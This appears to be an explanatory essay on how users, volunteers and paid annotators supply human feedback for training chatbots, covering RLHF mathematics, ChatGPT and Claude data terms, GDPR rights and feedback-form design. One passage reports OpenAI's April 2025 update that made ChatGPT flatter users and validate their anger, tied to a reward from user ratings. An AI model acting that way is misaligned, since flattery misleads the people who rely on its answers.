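# Users as Suppliers of Raw Data: Labour, Agency and Fair Terms in Human Feedback for AI Models

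## How human feedback trains a model, and who gives it

Human feedback is people's judgements of a model's answers, such as which of two answers is better, whether an answer deserves a thumbs-up, or how a bad answer should have read. Companies that build chatbots use these judgements to train and test new models. A contributor is anyone who supplies them. Some contributors are ordinary customers who press a rating button while using a chatbot, some compare models on public websites without pay, and some do the work for a wage. Critics complain that developers treat all of them as sources of raw data and give them little say over the model and little share of the income from it.

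Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to draft a letter about a broken boiler. Two drafts appear side by side, with a request to pick the better one. The tenant picks the left one, mostly because it is shorter. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; web version current to November 2026) reproduces a real choice of this kind from ChatGPT. The two answers were very close in content, which Lambert takes as a sign of how noisy such data can be.

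The company now holds a preference comparison, a record that a person preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. The record doesn't include the tenant's reason, which was that the letter was shorter. Some companies would use the record only to see which of two candidate models people like more, but suppose this one trains a model on it.

### From one choice to the next model

After its first training on internet text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on example questions and answers until it replies to people. The tenant's choice is used after that, in reinforcement learning from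 human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a predictor of human judgements scores highly.

**Collecting comparisons.** In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, people picked the best of four answers, since reading the prompt takes time and offering more answers spreads that time over more options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT with a procedure that later developers copied, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded far more comparisons than prompts.

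**Fitting a reward model.** The developer then takes a second copy of the language model and alters it to put out a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. This is the reward model. The usual way to connect its numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so A should win 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing, because only the gap matters.

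Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each recorded choice is −log P, where P is the probability the model had given it. A choice therefore changes the model more when the model had considered it unlikely. If the model had already given the tenant's draft 73%, the click widens the gap between the two drafts' scores only a little, but if it had given that draft 27%, the click widens it almost three times as much.

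People disagree about which answer is better, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent that disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If some people like short letters and others like thorough ones, the split just narrows the gap between the two letters' scores. Some interfaces let people mark an answer as much better or slightly better, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before fitting the model.

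**Training against the reward model.** The chatbot writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. No person judges these answers. The reward model, trained partly on the tenant's click, can score any number of letters to landlords.

The grader is only a stand-in for people, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

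maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for how far the model's answers have drifted from the starting model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures that drift. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models are identical. The developer sets β, which determines how strongly drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary internet text, because RLHF alone had made it somewhat worse on public benchmarks.

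The people who judge answers have no part in setting β, but it affects how closely the finished model reflects the split in their opinions. At the exact optimum of this objective, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two possible letters start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the finished model writes the favoured letter 73% of the time, which matches the split among the judges. At β = 0.1, it writes that letter more than 99.99% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a 73–27 split can still produce a model that almost always writes the favoured letter.

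A newer family of methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

Human feedback can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers wrote that they had trained the model to follow "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

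A developer that relies on people's judgements has to keep collecting them, because comparisons work best when they concern answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Old comparisons therefore lose value as the model changes. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, according to Lambert.

### Deliberate signals and signals read from behaviour

The tenant knew that the click was a judgement, so it counts as explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating, vote or comment. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recorded the feedback options in ChatGPT in May 2023. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, type a comment, or regenerate an answer and mark the second attempt as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that these features draw out quick, individual remarks about performance and little else.

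Implicit feedback is a signal that a developer infers from users' behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion or rephrasing a question. Lambert also includes time spent on a page and closing the tab. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined each user's second message in two collections of real chatbot conversations for signs of dissatisfaction with the first reply. Earlier work had mostly steered models away from replies that drew complaints. This paper also used the content of the complaints. If someone asked for more detail, the researchers trained the model to give that detail in its first reply. The paper's subtitle calls the signal "noisy", which is fair, since people follow up for many reasons. The user probably thought of the follow-up only as part of the conversation.

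Even with explicit feedback, the developer decides what a click means. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared three buttons in Meta's AI assistant: thumbs-up, thumbs-down and "Love". It measured how each correlated with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the product. A ten-point rise in the share of thumbs-up feedback on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of retention. Love had the strongest correlation, and users tended to give it to encouraging, positive replies, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict it. A user who pressed Love may have meant "thanks, that was kind", but the researchers chose it as the training signal partly because it correlated with retention.

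OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people and validate their doubts and anger, and how the company began to withdraw it three days later. The programmer Willison (2025) highlights the post's explanation that the update had added a new reward signal based on ordinary users' ratings, and that the company believed its changes in combination had weakened its main reward signal. Because the update included several changes, the ratings may not have been the only cause.

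### Training and evaluation

Feedback can be used to train a model, which changes its parameters, or to evaluate an existing model, for example to compare it with a rival or decide whether to release it. The same click can serve either purpose, and the person clicking usually cannot tell which. In a training example from Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI took ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, added further comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

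Feedback used to evaluate models can influence what developers aim for even if it never enters a training set, because developers try to raise their models' scores. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the best-known public comparison site, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or call a tie. Lambert, who helped build the open model Tülu 3, says that training it on preferences substantially increased the chatty quality that Arena rewards.

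### Three kinds of contributor

Users come for the product and give feedback along the way. They supply thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments, occasional side-by-side choices and a great deal of implicit feedback, all unpaid. They also know what they wanted, which nobody else does. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged and could misread the writer's intent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests the value of users' knowledge by having models revise an answer with and without the user's criticism. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the score rose from 48.5% without the criticism to 54.7% with it. The gain is modest, but the researchers report gains throughout that comparison.

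Volunteers on public sites such as Arena compare model answers without pay, typically by choosing the one they prefer. These sites are built for comparison, whereas a user's feedback click comes in the middle of some other task.

Annotators are contributors paid to judge, write or correct model answers, and they do the widest range of work. InstructGPT's contractors wrote model answers for the first stage of training, ranked outputs for the reward model, and then graded the finished product. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes generalists, who label large volumes of generic material, from specialists such as doctors and lawyers, who check answers in their own field. Both often work through labour platforms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers. Lambert describes a fairly small contract worth about $500,000, with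 weekly deliveries over six weeks and an expectation that the buyer will throw out much of the early material. Pay and conditions vary enormously, and some annotators in Kenya reportedly earned under $2 an hour.

Annotators also work to instructions, which raises the question of whose judgement they are giving. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. An annotator can act as an extension of the designers, guessing what they would have said. The designers may then overrule the annotator whenever they like, since the aim is only to reproduce their own view. An annotator can also supply evidence about something the designers do not know, such as whether a medical claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or a representative group of annotators can hold some authority, so that their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even when the designers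 disagree. Coyne argues that developers mix these roles without saying so. Much of the dispute over "raw data" is about contributors who think they are supplying evidence or exercising authority, while the developer treats them as extensions of the designers.

### What machines now judge

People no longer make most of the judgements in training. Lambert's account, the most current one, is roughly as follows. Text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that teach a model to follow instructions, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For mathematics and code, developers use answers that a program can check, and the reward depends on the result. For tasks with no single right answer, a language model can grade against a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt, usually also by a language model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, already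 used a model for some of the comparisons, choosing between answers according to written principles.

Price explains a lot of this. In 2026, one human preference comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a capable model's judgement costs less than a cent.

Developers still pay for human feedback. Lambert reports that leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well. NVIDIA has combined human preferences bought through Scale AI with feedback from models. Developers also want people to write new prompts, handle very difficult tasks and settle the correct answers in benchmarks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are less noisy but more biased, so they repeat the same mistakes consistently.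 Outsiders don't know how the leading labs divide the work between people and models, so there is little public evidence that human feedback has become marginal or that it remains indispensable.

### The complaint

The case against the developers is that they write the question, pick who will answer it, decide how to combine the answers, set β, and own the resulting model, while the contributor only chooses A or B. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the feedback features in chatbots reinforce "power imbalances between users, the public, and companies developing LLMs". Annotators are paid, but some do not know whom they are working for. Privacy International cites Kenyan workers whose projects had names like "Pillbox Bratwurst" and who had no idea what they were training. The judgements are valuable enough that labs guard them from competitors. The tenant did unpaid work that annotators are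 paid to do, and may then pay a subscription to use the improved model.

Developers have real replies. The tenant got a letter out of it, could have ignored the request, and will benefit if the next model writes better ones. A stray click is also a worse product than a comparison from someone who has read ten pages of instructions, so the annotator's price is not the tenant's lost wage. And a wage freely accepted is normally thought to settle the account. How far these replies succeed depends on facts that differ from one arrangement to the next. Anyone assessing a particular arrangement has to find out:

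1. **What did the contributor agree to?** This covers the terms on paper, and also whether the person could know about the use of their feedback, refuse it, or withdraw it later.
2. **What can the feedback change?** A judgement might alter a model's tone, or its policy on a contested subject, or nothing at all.
3. **What is it worth?** One click and a million clicks may need different answers, and so may an expert's correction that the developer could not easily get elsewhere.
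4. **Who is paid?** Money can stop at the developer or the labour platform before it reaches the person who made the judgement, and some contributors receive a service in place of money.
5. **Is the exchange fair?** The first four answers are evidence for this one without deciding it. A well-paid specialist may have no say over the model, and a user who earns nothing may still think the bargain a good one.

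## Checking what users agree to and what they give up

The tenant who picked the shorter letter had already accepted a contract by using the chatbot. Companies spread its details over several documents. Terms of use set out what each side may do, a privacy policy covers personal data, and help pages explain the settings. An assessor should read all three, because one may contain an exception to a promise in another. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, state that users can opt out of training. The main exception is in the frequently asked questions on a help page, *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic includes the same exception in the contract itself, its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Retention periods are in separate documents, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

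| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Terms effective 1 January 2026; US privacy policy updated 18 May 2026; help pages without a fixed date | Terms effective 8 October 2025; privacy policy effective 8 July 2026; help pages without a fixed date |
| **Training by default?** | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro accounts | The terms allow it unless the user opts out; new users choose at signup |
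| **How to refuse** | Settings, then Data controls, then turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off the model improvement setting in Privacy Settings |
| **Chats the user deletes** | OpenAI removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for security, law and copies it has already de-identified | Anthropic removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for law and policy violations |
| **Copies kept for training** | No fixed limit stated | Up to five years, de-identified |
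| **A rating after opting out** | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic stores the related conversation and reserves the right to train on it |
| **Business customers** | No training by default | No training by default, but ratings are an exception |

The help pages are awkward to use as evidence. OpenAI's shows only how long ago the company changed it ("1 hour ago"), so anyone relying on it should save a dated copy.

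The ChatGPT switch also covers less than its name suggests. Voice mode has a separate control, and so does the extra context that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can collect from a programmer's files. OpenAI may still train on sessions from people with access to its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work after they turn the main switch off. The company says this helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse.

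Before 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the new terms as allowing training unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) instead presents the change as a new choice for users, who had until 8 October 2025 to choose and could not continue using Claude after that without choosing. Both descriptions are accurate. A forced choice is better than a silent default because everyone at least sees the question, but opt-out terms treat a user who never touches the setting as having agreed to training, which the earlier terms did not.

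Both companies give reasons for wanting the chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* cites accuracy, general capability and safety. Anthropic expected the data to improve coding and reasoning, and to make its detection of harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. These benefits are plausible and users share in them, but they don't explain why business customers get the opposite default.

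Payment does not explain the difference either, because Plus and Pro subscribers pay too. Companies buying for thousands of staff have confidential material and lawyers to insist on protecting it, and they can take a large contract elsewhere. Some business customers have negotiated agreements under which Anthropic retains no data, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Their bargaining power has limits, though. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days on every platform, for safety work. Still, developers can run a chatbot without training on customers' conversations by default, as the business terms show, but they choose to ask more of consumers.

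The same checks apply to Google's Gemini and Meta AI. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for Gemini allowed the company to keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them. That year, Meta began training on questions that adults in the EU asked Meta AI, and offered them a form for objecting. Both companies revise these terms often, so an assessor should check the current terms before relying on either point.

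### One click after opting out

Suppose the tenant has turned training off. They ask for a letter about the boiler, mention that they are two months behind on the rent, paste in the landlord's last email, and get a good draft. If they press thumbs-up, OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including the mention of overdue rent and the landlord's email.

Anthropic's arrangement is much the same. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation related to the feedback for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. It also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

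There is a decent argument for the exception. A thumbs-up is nearly useless without the answer it refers to, and the answer often makes no sense without the earlier messages. The user also acted deliberately, which is not true of implicit feedback. At least some of the forms also give notice at the right moment. OpenAI notes in the feedback form for its developer tools that it may use the current chat for training.

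A person who has switched training off has already refused to let the company train on their conversations. If they later press a small icon to say that a letter about their rent arrears is good, that is weak evidence that they have changed their mind. The company could ask again before overriding the setting, or offer to send the rating without the conversation. An assessor should press the button in a test account to check how clear the notice is, because this can't be judged from the help page.

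The business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that rating a conversation can allow it to be used for training, even though employees' conversations are excluded by default. It adds that the owner of a company's account can disable the rating buttons for everyone, while individual users can only choose not to press them.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes participation as a ladder, which offers a way to judge arrangements like this. People first need enough information to decide, then a real opportunity to refuse, and only then can they have agency, which includes some power to shape the results. The paper draws on earlier work arguing that broad terms of service cannot produce real consent. Its own evidence is interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Its main concern is people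 with no direct contract with an AI company, so the findings don't transfer neatly to ChatGPT customers, who have a contract and an opt-out setting, but the ladder is still useful. An opt-out gives the tenant an opportunity to refuse, though the feedback exception weakens it for anyone who doesn't know about it, and neither gives users any power over what the model learns.

### Free feedback and the ban on training rivals

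In OpenAI's one-sentence feedback clause, users agree that the company may use their feedback "without restriction or compensation to you". Anthropic's clause also rules out payment, and specifies that giving feedback is optional.

Software companies used such clauses long before chatbots, so that a customer who suggested a feature couldn't later demand a royalty. The word "feedback" now covers more. Anthropic's definition includes ratings, and the company stores the conversation as part of the feedback, so the clause, read literally, gives Anthropic free use of the conversation as well as the rating. Users still own what they typed, and privacy law still applies to it, but their ownership is worth less if Anthropic may use the text however it chooses.

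The second clause restricts what users may do. OpenAI's users may not use ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's consumer terms are broader, since they forbid using Claude to develop any competing product or service, with training AI models as one example. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also bar business customers from using output for competing AI models, though a 2025 agreement from OpenAI made the ban subject to a "Permitted Exception".

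Together, these clauses look lopsided. The company may train its model on the tenant's words and judgements without paying for them, but the tenant may not use the model's output to train a rival, even with a paid subscription. How much this matters depends on who the user is.

The ban barely affects the tenant, who was never going to train a language model. Both companies assign their rights in the output to the user, so the tenant owns the letter as far as the law allows and can send, sell or publish it. If the exchange is unfair to this tenant, the reason is the companies' free use of the tenant's feedback or the weak opt-out.

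Suppose, by contrast, that a tenants' union has collected 20,000 of its members' conversations about repairs and wants to use them to train a small housing-law model that the members control. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover the prompts, which belong to the members. But a preference comparison is a judgement about two answers written by OpenAI's model, and without those answers, a record of which one a member chose is meaningless. So if the planned model counts as a competitor, the ban on using output in practice also covers the members' own judgements. Whether a small housing model competes with ChatGPT is a matter of interpretation, and a union without a legal budget may not want to risk a dispute over it.

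Neither company gives a reason for the ban in its consumer terms, but the commercial case is easy to guess. A strong model's answers are now among the most useful training material, as developers' own heavy reliance on them shows. A rival who could copy them freely would get much of the benefit of the original research without paying for it. A model trained on copied answers may also lack the original's safeguards. These are good reasons to stop a large competitor from collecting millions of answers, but weaker reasons to stop a union from using its own members' conversations. A narrower clause could distinguish the two by volume or purpose.

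So the ban does make the exchange one-sided for people who might build something, a small but important group because it includes anyone trying to set up an alternative. For everyone else, other clauses do more to make it one-sided, such as the one in OpenAI's terms that rules out class actions. A single click is worth too little to justify a claim, so requiring people to bring claims individually protects the company from nearly all of them, although OpenAI's terms do provide for arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches.

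### What withdrawal can achieve after training

OpenAI and Anthropic make different promises to users who opt out late. OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations. Anthropic also excludes their earlier chats from future training, and it does the same for any chat a user deletes. Both promises cover only future training, and Anthropic says that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

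Suppose the tenant rates a letter in March, the company starts a training run in April, and the tenant changes the setting in May. The company can delete the stored conversation and leave it out of the next dataset, but removing the tenant's influence from the reward model is harder. The tenant's comparison slightly changed a very large number of parameters, and every other comparison changed the same ones, so the tenant's contribution isn't stored separately. To remove it exactly, the company would have to refit the reward model without that comparison, then repeat the chatbot's training against the new reward model. If the company has since used the chatbot's answers to train a successor, the comparison has influenced that model too.

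Researchers have developed methods that try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model with less computation than retraining, but these are approximations, and their success is hard to verify. No developer is likely to retrain a model to remove one click. The click's effect was probably too small to detect, so the tenant has little to fear from leaving it in the model, unless the model memorised something personal from the conversation. Both companies say they try to reduce the personal information in their training data.

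The timing of withdrawal weakens users' bargaining position more than the technical limits on it do. Old comparisons lose value as the model changes, so by the time a user withdraws a rating, the company has probably already got most of its use from it. Withdrawing a rating after two years therefore deprives the company of very little compared with refusing to give it.

Deletion can also fail for reasons unrelated to training. In 2025 a court order required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, including temporary ones (VentureBeat, *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*), which upset users who had relied on the delete button.

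### European rights, and where they run out

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights that no contract can remove, and the UK has kept a similar version. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August 2026, lists statutory rights that users "have". Its US policy lists rights that users may have, depending on where they live, and leaves out the right to object.

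The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs before using them, which protects the user from a curious employee. But under the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to tell whose record it holds doesn't have to provide access to the record, erase it or transfer it, unless the person supplies information that identifies it. The tenant might manage this by sending in the text of the conversation and the date, but most people won't have kept them.

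If the company can find the record, a user who requests **access** should receive the stored conversation, the rating and an explanation of what the company uses them for. The response won't show whether the rating changed the model or what the rating was worth. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's warning that rights over its training data "are limited" and the process "complex". Anthropic commits to answering European requests within a month, or three months if the request is complicated.

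The right to **object** applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets it use data without asking, provided the person's own interests don't outweigh the company's. After an objection, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the company relied on consent instead, the person can withdraw it, and the company can't override the withdrawal for any reason. Withdrawal isn't retrospective, so training that was lawful in April stays lawful when the tenant withdraws in May.

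It therefore matters which legal ground covers a thumbs-up, and Anthropic's policy has become less clear about it. In the January 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas's comparison, the entry for model training listed consent "when users submit Feedback". The July version lists scientific research, consent and legitimate interests together, without saying which applies to what. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the July revision as adding clarity about legal grounds, but that is hard to see in this entry. Anthropic updates the policy regularly, so it is safer to check the live version before relying on the wording.

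**Erasure** works well for a chat that is still in the user's account. It works less well for training copies, because OpenAI's promise to delete within 30 days excludes data it has de-identified and detached from the account. The GDPR also lets a company refuse erasure that would seriously impair scientific research, so Anthropic's new reference to research may be important. European regulators decide case by case whether a trained model contains personal data, and a click that changed some parameters by a tiny amount is unlikely to count.

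The right to **move** data offers only limited help with the tenants' union's problem. It lets people take the data they have provided to another service, in a format a computer can read. But it applies only when the company processes the data under consent or a contract, so a company relying on legitimate interests can refuse. It also covers only what the person provided, which excludes the reward model and anything else the company derived. OpenAI lets individual users export their chat history regardless of where they live, which may be more useful than the legal right. An exported chat includes the model's answers, so a user who wants to give it to a rival for training has to check the ban on competing models first.

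These rights belong to the product's users. Volunteer voters on Arena accept a different set of terms, and annotators sign contracts.

### When the company is sold

A user who agrees to one company's terms may later be dealing with another. OpenAI's privacy policies allow it to transfer personal data, along with its other assets, to a successor in a bankruptcy, and Anthropic's policy has a similar clause. OpenAI's policies also allow it to disclose the data to other parties to such a deal while they are examining it.

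If the company behind the tenant's chatbot went bankrupt, creditors could hope to sell the stored chats, with the rent arrears and the landlord's email in them. A court would normally have to approve the sale, but these clauses don't oblige the company to ask the tenant again.

The tenant would probably get none of the proceeds. The money from a bankruptcy sale goes first to creditors, and writing the chats does not make a user a creditor. If a buyer bid for the whole business, no one could tell from the price what the chats alone were worth.

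If the data moved to a new owner, the service could continue with its users' histories intact, which many users would presumably prefer. But someone who trusted the old owner has no particular reason to trust the new one.

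## Checking how far a contributor's judgement can change a model

The tenant thinks the chatbot's letters are too long and is happy for the company to train on a rating that reflects this. The terms don't oblige the company to act on the rating. Its effect depends on what the feedback form can record, how the developer combines it with other people's ratings, and who makes the final decision about how the model behaves.

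An assessor can test the form in a few minutes with an ordinary account. Developers rarely publish how they combine ratings, so checking this takes some arithmetic and help from academic studies. An assessor may only learn who has the final say when a developer and its contributors disagree.

### What the form lets a person say

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after the product launched. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons, 62.9% had marked a regenerated answer as better, worse or the same, and 29.0% had typed a comment. Nearly everyone who had used these features found them easy to use.

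Of the 152 people who had typed a comment, only 11.2% (about 17) had heard back from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with the reply. Almost half of the 152 (47.4%) neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had dealt with their reason for writing, presumably because they had no way to tell.

Cooper and Zafiroglu then examined what the interface demands, encourages, discourages and refuses. It demanded a conversation with ChatGPT before any feedback, which excluded people who are affected by the chatbot's output but don't use it, such as the landlord who receives the tenant's letter. It encouraged quick ratings from individuals and discouraged feedback from groups. It also refused changes to feedback already given, so a user who learned a week later that the letter had got the law wrong could not revise the thumbs-up.

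A tenants' union would quickly run into these limits. Its members might spend an evening agreeing on how a chatbot should explain a landlord's duty to repair, but the form has no place for what they agreed. If the union asked 400 members to press thumbs-down, the company would receive 400 separate clicks on 400 different answers.

OpenAI first invited broader feedback through a December 2022 contest for free-form reports of risks and harms, with $500 in credits for winners. By May 2024, users who pressed thumbs-down saw a set of ready-made reasons. Cooper and Zafiroglu think OpenAI settled for the feedback it could process most easily. They also think the form explains why social and ethical worries were the least common motive for commenting. The survey can't establish that, because no respondent used a different form. These worries may be less common because users care most about the task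 they want help with, such as an essay.

The researchers acknowledge other limits in the sample. They recruited through their own social media accounts, technical forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, where they screened for chatbot use and feedback. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63.1% were men, and 41.0% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. The percentages therefore describe keen early users in 2023 and are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers press a feedback button today.

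Usage data suggest that most answers get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a Love reaction. These reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and chats where people were bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to say goodbye. Meta's engineers selected examples so that loved answers made up 10% of the reward model's training data, and labelled the rest as not loved. A person who gives Love reactions therefore has far more influence than a person who never reacts, whose silence can count against a good answer in the training data.

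Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied how companies could ask better questions. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and benchmarked the 32 that had a feedback tool, including ChatGPT, Gemini and six eBay features. The paper's sample screenshots date from March 2025. Companies almost always asked about bad answers and much less often about good ones. Some forms had no option for bias or offensive content, and some allowed only one reason per complaint. Where a form had a privacy notice, it usually appeared after the click, when the vote might already have been sent.

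The researchers asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, lawyers and engineers, to score a selection of these tools for usability. They then built a prototype for eBay's own AI features and watched 13 eBay users try it. Each user imagined a problem, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and tried to report it. The prototype kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking thumbs-down opened a form with eight ready-made reasons and an optional text box. Users who submitted the form then saw a thank-you message with a link to unsend their feedback.

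Most participants liked having reasons to choose from, and several thought that picking one and adding details would make the company more likely to use their feedback. A form built specifically for AI features also made participants more confident that the company was paying attention. But most didn't realise, or weren't sure, that they could pick several reasons, and many missed the unsend link until the researchers pointed it out. Some who had a more serious problem to report, such as harmful content, ignored the thumbs at first and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote. A company that counts only thumbs-down clicks may therefore miss some of the most serious complaints.

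This is decent evidence that people can find a form clearer and more inviting, but not that the clearer form gives them more influence, since nobody trained a model on the results. The tests also had only 13 participants and no comparison group, so they can't show much about the wider public. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, though the academic researchers ran and analysed the user tests. eBay's involvement would be more worrying if the paper claimed that the company acts on what users send.

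### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose 100 tenants compare the same two letters. Sixty prefer the short one (A) and 40 prefer the thorough one (B). The reward model fits these choices best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, because that gap gives A a 60% chance of winning. At this stage the scores still reflect the split, since anyone could work out from them that 40% of people preferred B.

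Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the split. If the model started out equally likely to write either letter, its final odds are the tenants' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. With tenants' odds of 1.5 to 1 and β at 0.1, the model's odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it writes the short letter about 98% of the time.

| Penalty weight (β) | Model's odds for A over B | How often the model writes A |
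|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

By the same arithmetic, if one of the 40 changes sides, the model writes A 98.9% of the time instead of 98.3%, which nobody would notice. If the tenants had split 50–50, one person changing sides would have moved the model from 50% to 60%. A contributor's influence therefore depends on how evenly everyone else has divided, and contributors never learn this. Real reward models fit huge numbers of comparisons at once, so no single click affects a single letter this much, but a few judgements can still tip the result on close questions.

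Habits that the starting model picked up from internet text can also outweigh what most contributors prefer. If the starting model wrote the short letter only 1% of the time, then with β at 0.1 the finished model writes it 37% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme version of this "preference collapse". With no penalty, the model that earns the highest reward always gives the majority's answer. They admit that the result is almost trivial mathematically. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, reports that the effect is worst for groups underrepresented in the preference data.

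Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that makes the model's probabilities match the reward model's. The model would then write the short letter 60% of the time and the thorough one 40%. They want this only for questions without a single correct answer. Otherwise, a model would give the wrong date for a battle 10% of the time if 10% of its judges believed that date.

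Matching the model's answers to the split in votes represents the minority, but fewer people get what they want. If the model always writes the short letter, 60 of the 100 tenants get the one they wanted. If it picks at random in proportion to the votes, only 52 do: 36 of the 60 who wanted a short letter and 16 of the 40 who wanted a thorough one. Matching makes sense where variety is itself valuable, for example when millions of people ask about a contested question and ought not to hear a single view. To write the letter a particular tenant wants, the model needs information about that tenant, or it can simply prompt them for the length.

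### Whose preferences an average hides

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider. Unusually, each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see whose preferences an average hides. People's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

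In one experiment, the researchers used the data to simulate many small, randomly drawn panels of Americans, each choosing for everyone the model it rated highest on average. They then checked how the rest of the population had rated each panel's choice. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

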